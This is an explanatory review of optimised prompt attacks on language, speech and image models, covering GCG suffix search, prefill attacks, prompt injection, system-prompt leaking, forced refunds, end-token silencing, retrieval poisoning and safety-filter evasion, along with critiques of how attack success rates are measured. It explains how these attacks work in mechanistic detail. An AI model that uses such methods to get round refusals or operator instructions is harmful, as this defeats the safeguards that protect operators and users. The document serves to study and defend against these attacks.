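# Jailbreaks and other optimised prompt attacks: what they share and what that says about refusal training

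## Refusal training and optimised attack text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play or invented scenarios. Since 2023, researchers have also found them by automated search, in which a program makes small changes to a piece of text and keeps those that make the wanted reply more likely. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Nothing in the search is specific to refusals, and with other goals it has made models produce false statements, leak their instructions and generate replies that do not stop.

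This overlap can be read in three ways. A jailbreak may be one case of a general attack that all such models are vulnerable to. It may instead exploit a weakness that refusal training itself leaves behind. Or the attacker's goal may matter so much that jailbreaks and other optimised prompt attacks are separate problems, each needing its own defence. Which reading is correct affects how much protection a developer can expect from a fix aimed only at refusals.

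### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Models with chat training also work by continuing a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's software library for running models.

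The model therefore receives a conversation as one long string. A template joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies, with special markers to show who wrote what. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions the model learns in training, and two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different ones.

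*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the layout for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, where outside material such as a tool's output enters the same string as another message. When instructions conflict, the format ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The model has to learn this ranking in training, because a developer's instruction and a web page both arrive as tokens in one stream.

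Refusals also come from training. A base model, which has only been trained on a huge body of text, continues harmful text as readily as any other. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that developers then apply. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback steers it towards replies that human annotators prefer, which for harmful requests are usually refusals. Such training often puts high probability on refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). These first tokens matter because a reply tends to continue as it began, as a refusal after "I cannot" or as an answer after "Sure, here is". Training makes the second opening very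 unlikely but not impossible, and an attacker can try to raise its probability.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses attack text $x$ to solve

$$\min_{x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t \mid c_{\text{before}},\, x,\, c_{\text{after}})\big]$$

Here $t$ is the target output, the words or action the attacker wants. The context before, $c_{\text{before}}$, is everything that precedes the attack text, such as the system prompt and often the request. The context after, $c_{\text{after}}$, includes at least the markers that open the model's reply. The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The expectation averages over all the contexts in which the attack text should work, and is unnecessary if there is only one.

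For a jailbreak, $t$ is usually just a target opening, the first words of a compliant reply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not targeting a full harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote may be improbable for that model. A fixed answer also fits only one request. Targeting only the word "Sure" fails too, because attack text that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make "Sure" likely. The paper's target opening therefore restates the request in the affirmative, and the attack relies on the model to continue from there. Carlini and colleagues had used the same shortcut to elicit toxic text.

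As an optimisation problem, an attack with another goal differs from a jailbreak only in its target output $t$ or its loss. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, set out the problem in this general form, with context on both sides of the attack text. When they made $t$ an arbitrary series of numbers, 256 attack tokens got Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, to produce the series every time. If $t$ is the system prompt in $c_{\text{before}}$, the same search looks for text that makes the model leak its hidden instructions. The loss can also be something other than the log-probability of a target, such as the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of another model. The formula doesn't show whether these attacks and jailbreaks work for the same reason.

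### One step of the search

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot improve an attack by changing a word slightly, as one can by changing the brightness of a pixel. Testing every replacement for each token is too slow, because with 20 attack tokens and a vocabulary of tens of thousands, a single round would take hundreds of thousands of model runs.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), Zou and colleagues' method, uses the model's gradients to shorten the list of token swaps to test. For each position in the attack text and each token in the vocabulary, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood there. GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps for 20 positions, and draws 512 of them at random. It then runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the true loss, because the gradient estimate holds only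 for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and repeats the process from that prompt. The main experiments used 500 steps, or about a quarter of a million trial prompts for one piece of attack text.

As a toy example of the loss, suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole target then has probability 0.004, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 5.52. GCG then finds a swap that raises the three probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The target's probability is now 0.108, and the loss is 2.23. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first token, where a refusal and a compliant answer start to differ.

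The model may still refuse even though the target has become 27 times as likely. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.7 and the software always picks the most likely token, the reply will be a refusal and the search must continue. Once the total loss falls below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half, so software that always picks the most likely token will produce the target. Producing this opening does not guarantee a jailbreak, because the model can still decline or drift off topic afterwards.

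### Where the method came from

The search method now used to defeat refusals is older than refusal training. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that, placed before any input, would push a model to a chosen prediction. They took the gradient estimate from an earlier method, HotFlip. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other strings made question-answering models return an answer the researchers had picked, or made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model without safety training, write racist text. The researchers changed only the loss function between tasks.

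A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search for research other than attacks. It looked for the prompts that best brought out what a model had learned before anyone fine-tuned it for a task. With such a prompt, RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. The best prompts often made no sense to a human reader.

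However, text search at first did poorly against safety-trained chat models. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing methods in 2023. The better one had a success rate of 84% on GPT-2 in its most favourable setting, but no more than 8% on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training. They attributed the low rate to weak search methods rather than to Vicuna's robustness, because the same methods missed successful inputs that brute force had found. They predicted that better text attacks would follow.

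GCG appeared the same year and differs from AutoPrompt mainly in one small way. At each step, it considers replacements at all positions, while AutoPrompt tests them only at one position picked in advance. With the same number of trial prompts per step, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%, an early sign that GCG's results vary considerably between models.

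### Universal text, transfer and access

Attack text is universal if the same string works on many requests. Zou and colleagues searched for such a string by summing the losses for 25 harmful requests, adding each new request only after the current text worked on the earlier ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix succeeded on 88% of those 25 requests and on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

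Attack text transfers when it succeeds on a prompt, goal or model it was not optimised for. Transfer matters because GCG needs the model's weights and gradients (white-box access), while users of a commercial chatbot normally see only its replies (black-box access). An attacker can run the search on open models and try the resulting text on other models. A suffix optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.8% of those to Claude 2. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain part of that gap. Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In one run, success on other models rose in the first half and then fell, apparently because the text had become too closely fitted to the models used in the search.

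### Three things called "prefix"

Papers on these attacks use the word "prefix" for three different objects. Take a request to explain how to pick a lock.

An *attack prefix* is attack text that comes before the request, like the strings of Wallace and colleagues. GCG usually produces an *attack suffix*, which comes after the request. The attacker writes both as part of the prompt.

A *target opening* is the start of the reply that the attacker hopes for, such as "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". Zou and colleagues call it a prefix because it begins the answer. It appears only in the loss, not in the text the attacker sends to the model, and the search succeeds when the model produces it.

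A *prefill* is text that someone writes into the start of the model's reply, so that the model continues from it. Struppek and colleagues call this a "response prefix". A prefill may use the same words as a target opening, but the attacker doesn't have to search for a prompt that makes them likely, because they are already in the reply. In the toy case above, a prefill containing the first token would remove 4.61 of the 5.52 units of loss and leave 0.92 for the other two tokens. If refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens, a prefill largely bypasses it by supplying those tokens.

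The measurements fit that account. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and got harmful replies from every model. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most often without a prefill, but the most effective kind of prefill still succeeded on over 90% of requests when five variants were allowed per request.

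A prefill requires control over the assistant's turn. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but a company that serves its model online can withhold it. Developers long used prefills for harmless purposes, such as making a reply begin in a fixed data format. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists these uses and states that models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a prefill on the final assistant turn.

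### Jailbreak and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's or operator's task to the attacker's. Carlini and colleagues distinguish prompt injections from jailbreaks by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer forbade, whereas in a prompt injection the user is honest and a third party plants the text, for example in an email that the user's assistant will read. The injected instruction may be one that no safety training covers, such as forwarding an email, which is a normal task for an assistant.

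An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when hidden text makes an assistant write something it would normally refuse. Automated search can find text for either kind of attack, although a third party planting an injection usually knows less about the surrounding prompt and may need the text to go unnoticed.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack produces the intended behaviour, as judged by a stated test. What the rate means depends largely on that test. Zou and colleagues used two tests. For harmful strings, the model had to output the exact target, and for harmful requests, it had to make a reasonable attempt at the task. Geiping and colleagues measured how much of the target text appeared in the reply, averaged over 50 replies. A score of 50% on their measure could mean that half of the replies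 contained the full target and the rest contained none of it, or that every reply contained half of it.

How far the choice of test can move a result is clear from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, who ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each. They scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier assigns a risk score. The last test uses a language model, Qwen3-30B, to grade each reply for refusal, detail and persuasiveness under the published StrongREJECT rules. Averaged over the three models, some of the results were:

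| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

On Vicuna alone, GCG scored 90%, 36% and 34%. The translation attack's success rate collapsed because many replies merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 final Vicuna replies they reviewed. The tests cannot be ranked from lenient to strict, and a rate from one cannot be converted into a rate from another, because the classifier gives a lower success rate than the grader on nested fiction and a much higher one on translation.

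The cut-off for success differs as well. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), one automated judge counts a reply as a success if it scores 0.25 or higher, whereas Struppek and colleagues require 0.8 from both of their judges. These scores are on different scales, which makes the numbers even harder to compare. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, compared the success rates reported for attacks using their own judges with rates that required three judges to agree. The rates fell most for attacks whose own judges had been permissive.

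An attack's measured success rate depends on the number of tries, even when the test stays the same. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in a published comparison that reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for a rival method on a Llama 2 model. GCG was scored on one reply per request, and the rival on the best of 392. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting and with no attack text. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success.

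Errors by the judge can make two equally vulnerable models appear to differ. Suppose attacks succeed on half of the requests for each model, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it correctly identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these rates to show that equal accuracy is not enough for a fair comparison, because the kind of error also matters. This problem may be especially common with optimised attack text, because a gibberish suffix can lead a model to produce a reply that looks like an answer but has no useful content, and a judge may count that reply as a success.

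## The behaviours that optimised prompts have changed

In 2024, Geiping and colleagues used GCG for a wide range of goals besides jailbreaks. Their main target was Llama-2-7b-chat, partly because Meta had tuned it extensively for safety. They ran it with a system prompt that Meta had recently dropped because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. An attack on this model may therefore have to overcome a refusal even when its goal is harmless, so tests on systems that never refuse are a useful check.

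### Many goals on one chat model

The neutral case was a number sequence, which the attack made Llama-2-7b-chat produce in every trial. Nobody had trained the model to withhold numbers, but its chat training led it to open each reply with an agreement or a refusal, and without the attack it had a 0% chance of producing the sequence. A similar attack worked just as well on the 70-billion-parameter version. The search also succeeded in 100% of trials when limited to tokens without letters, such as punctuation, but in 31% when limited to single characters. Longer sequences needed longer attack texts, and the length needed may grow faster than the sequence, although random variation between searches makes the relationship hard to determine.

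Getting a model to swear is closer to a jailbreak, because Meta trained Llama 2 to answer hostile messages politely. Attack texts of 8 or 16 tokens made the 7-billion-parameter version swear every time, the 13-billion version 43% of the time, and Amber-Safe, another chat model, 33% of the time. The models often went back to normal immediately afterwards, and in some replies they objected to the swearing as if the user had written it.

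For false facts, the attack aimed to make the model say that the US president was Dwight Schrute, a character from the sitcom *The Office*, and that the capital was in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Without the attack, the model corrected such claims. The attack succeeded 83% of the time, and the model added further invented details.

Leaking the system prompt is a harder optimisation problem because the attacker doesn't know the target text. Geiping and colleagues therefore optimised one attack text over many system prompts and tested it on different ones. Although they also added an instruction never to reveal the prompt, the best attack text scored 90%. Other attack texts scored between 63% and 82% on the same model, and the rates were lower on Llama-2-13b-chat (62%) and Vicuna-13B (40%). A version that also made the model write a command to email the prompt to the attacker scored 55%.

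The refund test used an invented customer service chatbot for a car dealer. Its system prompt described its answers as legally binding and forbade refunds whatever the complaint. An attack of 64 tokens made the chatbot offer a full refund and ask for the customer's bank details in every trial. The rate fell to 41% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and to 10% when the attack text could not contain letters. This chatbot could only write text, but in an agent with access to tools, the target output could be the command that makes the payment.

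Two other goals concern when a reply stops. One is to delay the special token that a model produces to end its reply. To do this, the researchers used a short greeting repeated 24 times as the target output. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, while the longest of 50 normal replies had 178. Once the repetition had broken the normal chat pattern, the model produced gibberish rather than just repeating the greeting. An attacker could use this to run up a company's computing bill, although a strict limit on reply length would contain the cost.

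Geiping and colleagues optimised attack texts to make the model output its end token, which ends the reply. Texts of 16 tokens did this at once, whatever text came before them, and most of the published examples worked every time. The researchers suggest that such a text could in theory shut down an agent that its operators no longer control.

They also searched for the opposite of a jailbreak: texts that make the model refuse regardless of the preceding conversation. The resulting texts were full of words about bombs, guns, murder and requests for tutorials, which the researchers took as a clue to which harms Meta's training had focused on. They published examples but no success rate. An attacker could use such a text to exploit refusal training and make a service useless to honest users.

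Of these goals, only swearing clearly required the model to write something its safety training had taught it to avoid. Operator instructions protected the system prompt and the refund, but those instructions had nothing to do with harmful content. Nothing forbade a long reply or an early ending. The success rates don't show which of these obstacles was the weakest, because the attack texts ranged from 8 to 256 tokens and the targets from a single token to a whole system prompt.

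Some attacks failed, one because of its loss function rather than the search. When the researchers minimised the probability of a list of standard refusal phrases, Llama 2 still refused, but in imitation Shakespearean English, which lowered the loss without producing an answer. They also tried to push the model's internal values beyond what its number format can hold, which could spoil replies to other users whose requests the server was processing at the same time. The search could not raise the values far enough. It also did not find realistic attacks made only of invisible characters.

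These results come from small open models from 2023, and the rates may not hold for current ones. The search is still just as general, however. *Claudini* (2026), which automates the design of new attack algorithms, scores each algorithm by how far it lowers the loss across a set of target sequences, regardless of their content.

### Patterns in the attack texts

Most of these attack texts look like noise, but Geiping and colleagues found recurring patterns in them. The most common was imitating computer code. Many texts contained fragments of commands, such as one that defines a new term or rewrites an address. The model then seemed to follow the logic of a program and complete it instead of answering a person. This pattern appeared in attacks meant to make the model swear, leak its prompt, give refunds or end its output early.

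Switching language was most common in the swearing and leak attacks, which mixed in German, Russian or Chinese words. Hand-written jailbreaks often use languages that are rare in training data, but the optimised prompts mostly used common ones.

Some attack texts blurred the line between speakers by including pieces that resembled the markers between the user's turn and the model's. Others left a bracket or quotation mark open, and the model closed it after producing the unwanted output, as if it were still completing the user's message. The reply then often returned to normal. The researchers saw this pattern in the swearing and refund attacks.

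Other features depended on the goal. Leak attacks contained words such as "first" and programming terms related to repetition. Refund attacks told the model to say yes and named imaginary people who were supposedly giving it orders. The search also favoured "glitch tokens", strings that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary but rarely occur in its training data.

Imitating code and confusing the speakers have no special connection with harmful requests, so attacks with different goals may work in the same way. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers identified these patterns by reading the texts, which cannot show that a pattern caused an attack to succeed. Some of their tests suggest that no single pattern is essential. When they removed brackets and programming words from the allowed tokens, leaking the system prompt became harder but remained possible.

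### Wrong sums and wrong passages

Simple sums are a good test of truthfulness because they contain no harmful request to refuse and their correct answers are not in dispute. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, inserted misleading text into questions such as 2 + 2. One language model wrote an argument for a wrong answer, another answered the question with that argument included, and a program kept the argument if the answer was wrong. This search used no gradients, and the resulting attacks were readable English.

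The method produced errors in every model tested, including PaLM 2 (Google), GPT-4 (OpenAI) and Claude 2 (Anthropic). Getting a particular wrong answer was only slightly harder than getting any wrong answer. With one style of argument, every attack that caused an error produced the number the attacker had chosen. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones. GPT-4 wrote the most effective arguments, and the Claude models were the most resistant.

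Some of these errors are not simply failures of arithmetic. In one test the prompt asked for Z, where 2 + 2 = Z, then repeatedly stated that Z = 10 and ended with "Thus, Z=". A model that continues with 10 could be following the prompt's text. The researchers also used an ending that asked for 2 + 2 directly, which removes most of that ambiguity.

Freeman and colleagues then trained a PaLM 2 model to answer correctly despite the misleading arguments. The original model began answering wrongly after very few copies of the false statement, while the trained model answered correctly until the prompt contained thousands. But one hand-written attack in the style of a philosophical argument still worked, and changing a few characters at the end of a prompt could make other attacks succeed again. Too much of this training also damaged the model's ability to copy text. These models have all long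 since been replaced, so the study is evidence about how training affects this weakness, not about how often current models get sums wrong.

An attacker can also cause a false answer without changing how the language model writes. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first looks for relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the question. To find them, it turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the passages closest to the question. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, searched for short attack prefixes that move the question's vector towards a chosen wrong passage. One of their two loss functions was

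$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{wrong}}, e_{\text{question}}) + \lambda \cos(e_{\text{right}}, e_{\text{question}})$$

Here $e_{\text{question}}$ is the vector of the question with the prefix in front. The cosine measures similarity and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weight $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much moving away from the right passage counts in the loss. Suppose the question has a similarity of 0.8 to the right passage and 0.5 to the wrong one, which gives a loss of 1.3. A prefix that changes these values to 0.6 and 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.85 and makes the question more similar to the wrong passage than to the right one. The formula contains no target words, and refusal training is not involved in this stage.

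The researchers tested the prefixes on questions about actors, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates, and kept only questions for which the system had found the right passage without a prefix. Prefixes of five tokens put the wrong passage first in 31% to 68% of cases when GPT-J-6B produced the vectors, and in 11% to 38% with Mistral-7B. With a model built for retrieval, the prefixes needed ten tokens, and the rates ranged from 19% to 72%. These rates measure how often the system ranked a wrong passage first, not how often the language model gave a wrong answer. The researchers show examples in which the language model repeats the error, but it could also notice that a passage doesn't fit the question.

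On Mistral-7B, an adapted version of GCG put the wrong passage first in no more than 2% of cases. Hu and colleagues explain that a search from an ordinary starting point rarely gets close to the wrong passage, whereas theirs starts with important words from that passage. The comparison isn't quite even, because the adapted GCG was optimised only for similarity to the wrong passage, and not for distance from the right one. The starting words also help explain why the attack works. A question that contains words from a passage is more similar to it, so the retrieval program is partly working as intended when it ranks that passage first.

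A simple classifier that used only activity in the model's last layer could usually tell questions with these prefixes from questions with a harmless prefix of the same length. A version that needed more compute and used the model's attention weights did better in most cases.

### Speech models

A speech recogniser transcribes whatever it hears, so it has no refusals to overcome, but it can still be vulnerable to an attack prefix, a short sound played before the speech. *Muting Whisper* (2024) introduced a 0.64-second sound that made Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, return an empty transcript for more than 97% of recordings. The attack failed mostly on longer recordings.

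*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended this to language models that accept speech and follow written instructions. The attack targeted the end token, as Geiping and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 did. A 0.64-second sound was no longer enough, but a 3.2-second sound silenced Qwen2-Audio on nearly all recordings. It also worked when the written instruction asked for a translation instead of a transcript. On Granite-Speech, the attack silenced 98.5% of recordings when the software always took the most likely next token, but 46% when it compared several possible continuations and favoured longer ones.

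A different sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when the written instruction was to translate it into French. The model normally followed that instruction about 81% of the time, but under the attack about 96% of its output was English. The transcripts were nearly as accurate as those it produced when asked to transcribe, with 6% to 7% of words wrong instead of 5%, so the attack changed what the model did without damaging its ability to recognise speech.

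Ma and colleagues could also make the effect depend on the speaker's sex or language. One sound silenced 92% of recordings of women and 15% of recordings of men. Another silenced 85% of English recordings and no French ones. The model evidently uses information about the speaker's sex and language in a way that an attacker can exploit.

The newest of these results, in *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), cover more systems and conditions. The paper attacked 13 open speech recognisers with sounds that last about a second, each optimised for one model and one goal and then tested on speech that the search had not used. Sounds meant to insert a sentence at the start of the transcript succeeded 97.6% of the time on average. They left the rest of the transcript largely intact, although the share of wrong words after the inserted sentence ranged from 1% to 21% across models. Sounds meant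 to replace the whole transcript with a fixed command were tested on eight models and succeeded between 84% and nearly 100% of the time. They work partly by making the recogniser produce the end token straight after the command, so it never transcribes the real speech.

Liu and colleagues also played the sounds through loudspeakers in real surroundings, where the average rates were 91.5% for insertion and 89.5% for replacement. The false text can then reach a voice assistant or a program that takes meeting notes, which means that a system with no refusals passes an attacker's words to a system that may be able to refuse.

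Speech attacks are strong evidence that an optimised prefix can work even when there is no refusal to overcome, but weaker evidence about how easily text attacks succeed, because sound is continuous. A speech attack can adjust tens of thousands of values by tiny amounts and follow the gradient directly, whereas GCG has to replace whole tokens and test each replacement.

### Image generators with and without filters

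Attacks on image generators through text prompts again have to search over discrete tokens. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, had no chat training, and the generator itself could not decline a request in words. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) placed four attack tokens before phrases such as "a picture of the ocean" and tried to make the model draw something else, such as an aircraft. They excluded words closely related to the new object. The search used only the generated images and needed up to 10,000 trial prompts.

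An attempt counted as a success if an image classifier recognised the new object in most of five pictures. The better of two search methods succeeded 25% of the time for narrow categories of object and 37% for broad ones, while the other never succeeded. These rates may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose objects for which an easier version of the search had already worked. In the same study, prefixes made a Vicuna chat model answer ordinary questions with irrelevant or incoherent text.

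*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had the more precise goal of swapping one object in a Stable Diffusion image for another without affecting the rest. One of its test sets had 100 hand-written pairs of sentences, with the sentences in each pair differing by one noun. As with the ocean and the aircraft, the attack had to overcome the original prompt's meaning but did not have to overcome a safeguard.

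According to *PAST2HARM* (2026), commercial image services typically add one filter that checks the prompt and another that checks the finished image. Recent multimodal models such as GPT Image 2 also have safety training. Unlike a refusal, a filter's block comes from a separate program, so an attack can get past the filter without changing how the generator behaves.

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) measured the two steps separately. It combined two prompt filters with three versions of Stable Diffusion and tested altered versions of 150 prompts for sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe images. On average, 62% of the altered prompts passed the filter, but only 29% or 33% led to at least one unsafe picture in four attempts, depending on which automatic detector judged the pictures. About half of the prompts that passed had therefore lost the content the attacker wanted. A small text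 classifier let through 75% of the prompts, while a filter built on a language model let through 49%.

The gap between passing the safeguards and producing an unsafe image was wider on GPT Image 2. Li and colleagues found that 93% of their prompts passed the service's safeguards, but only 27% or 40%, depending on the detector, produced an unsafe image within four attempts. All the prompts from an older attack method passed, but according to one detector, none produced an unsafe image on the first attempt. Because the service doesn't disclose its safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether a harmless image results from the model's safety training, an intervention by the service or a prompt that had lost its meaning.

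Attackers can get past image safeguards without searching for an optimised prompt. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) used only plain-language rewording, such as presenting a request as art or education, and reports success rates of up to 74%. Attacks on these services can therefore succeed without exploiting the weakness to strange token sequences that GCG uses. The 74% isn't evidence that rewording works better than optimisation, because it is the highest figure from a different set of prompts and systems.

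### What the attacks alter

The table sorts the main results by the part of the system's behaviour that changes. Its percentages come from different tests, so they do not rank the goals by difficulty. The jailbreak result from Zou and colleagues is there for comparison.

| What changes | Goal | Source | Result | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Fixed number sequence | Geiping and colleagues | 100% | Habit of opening with agreement or refusal |
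| Content | Swearing | Geiping and colleagues | 100% on the 7B model, 43% on the 13B | Safety training |
| Content | Different object in an image | Maus and colleagues | 25% to 37% | Meaning of the original prompt |
| Content | Unsafe image | Li and colleagues | 29% to 33% on average | Separate prompt filter |
| Truthfulness | False facts | Geiping and colleagues | 83% | Tendency to correct false claims |
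| Truthfulness | Wrong sums | Freeman and colleagues | Errors in every model tested | Ability to do arithmetic |
| Truthfulness | Wrong passage retrieved | Hu and colleagues | 11% to 72% ranked first | Similarity to the right passage |
| Truthfulness | False transcript | Liu and colleagues | 84% to nearly 100% | The real speech |
| Confidentiality | Leaked system prompt | Geiping and colleagues | 90% | Operator's instruction |
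| Length | Very long replies | Geiping and colleagues | 128 to 6,019 tokens on average | No prohibition |
| Control flow | Reply ends at once | Geiping and colleagues | 100% for most attack texts | No prohibition |
| Control flow | Transcript instead of translation | Ma and colleagues | About 96% of output in English | Written instruction |
| Action | Promise of a forbidden refund | Geiping and colleagues | 100% | Operator's instruction |
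| Refusal | Refusal regardless of context | Geiping and colleagues | Examples only | Nothing; refusal training helps the attack |
| Refusal | Answer to a harmful request | Zou and colleagues | 84% of new requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal training |

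## The view that a jailbreak is one case of a general attack

Optimised prompts have achieved so many different goals that jailbreaks may be a special case of an older problem. Neural networks of many kinds, including language models, have adversarial inputs, which are designed to make them behave wrongly. A refusal comes from the same weights as every other reply, so people who hold this view see no reason why it should resist such inputs when other replies don't. In their account, refusal training makes some replies unlikely but doesn't remove the inputs that can still produce them.

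### From image classifiers to chat models

Much of the early research on adversarial inputs was about image classifiers, networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a label. An attacker with the network's gradients can calculate how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, then change many pixels slightly to raise that score. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network gives it the wrong label. Researchers have studied this since about 2013. Carlini and colleagues generalise from a decade of results that, for any trained network and any chosen behaviour, an attacker can almost always construct an input that produces that behaviour. The claim rests on experience and has not been proved as a theorem.

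They then tried the image method on chat models that accept pictures. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels for up to 500 steps to make the reply begin with a chosen abusive phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all four open models they tested. Two of these were versions of Mini GPT-4, one with instruction tuning and one with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the average change to the image was about the same for both. The language model receives an image as a series of vectors, placed where word vectors would otherwise go. The attack therefore proved that some vectors overcome the model's training, but not that any sequence of real words does.

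Two years later, several of the same researchers applied the general view to text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that the field had studied for a decade. In image research, simple variants of known attacks regularly broke defences from leading conferences, because the designers of those defences had tested them only against weak or fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model developers are repeating this mistake, and they broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each.

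However, they also describe a difference between images and text. Algorithms that need little computation break image defences far better than any person can, but gradient methods are slow and unreliable on text, where skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A person who wraps a request in a spy story may be exploiting a different weakness from the one an algorithm exploits by changing pixels.

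Errors are also harder to define for text prompts than for images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change, so a new label is wrong. Added text is always visible and can change what a prompt means, so a different reply can be reasonable. A jailbreak is a clear failure only if the prompt still contains the harmful request and the model answers it.

### A theorem about unwanted behaviour

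Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a version of the general view into a theorem. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. For example, $P_-$ might represent the rude people whose writing was in the training data. A prompt changes the weights. If the ill-behaved component is more likely than the other to write the prompt $s$, its weight $w$ goes up, by Bayes' rule:

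$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The theorem has three conditions. The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than zero. The ill-behaved component must have an average score of $\gamma$ or lower, with $\gamma$ below zero, whatever prompt it follows. It must also remain distinguishable from the well-behaved component, which means that each new sentence it writes favours it over the other by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If all three hold, then for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and its length in sentences is

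$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose the ill-behaved component has a weight of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, and each added sentence doubles those odds. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them slightly better than even.

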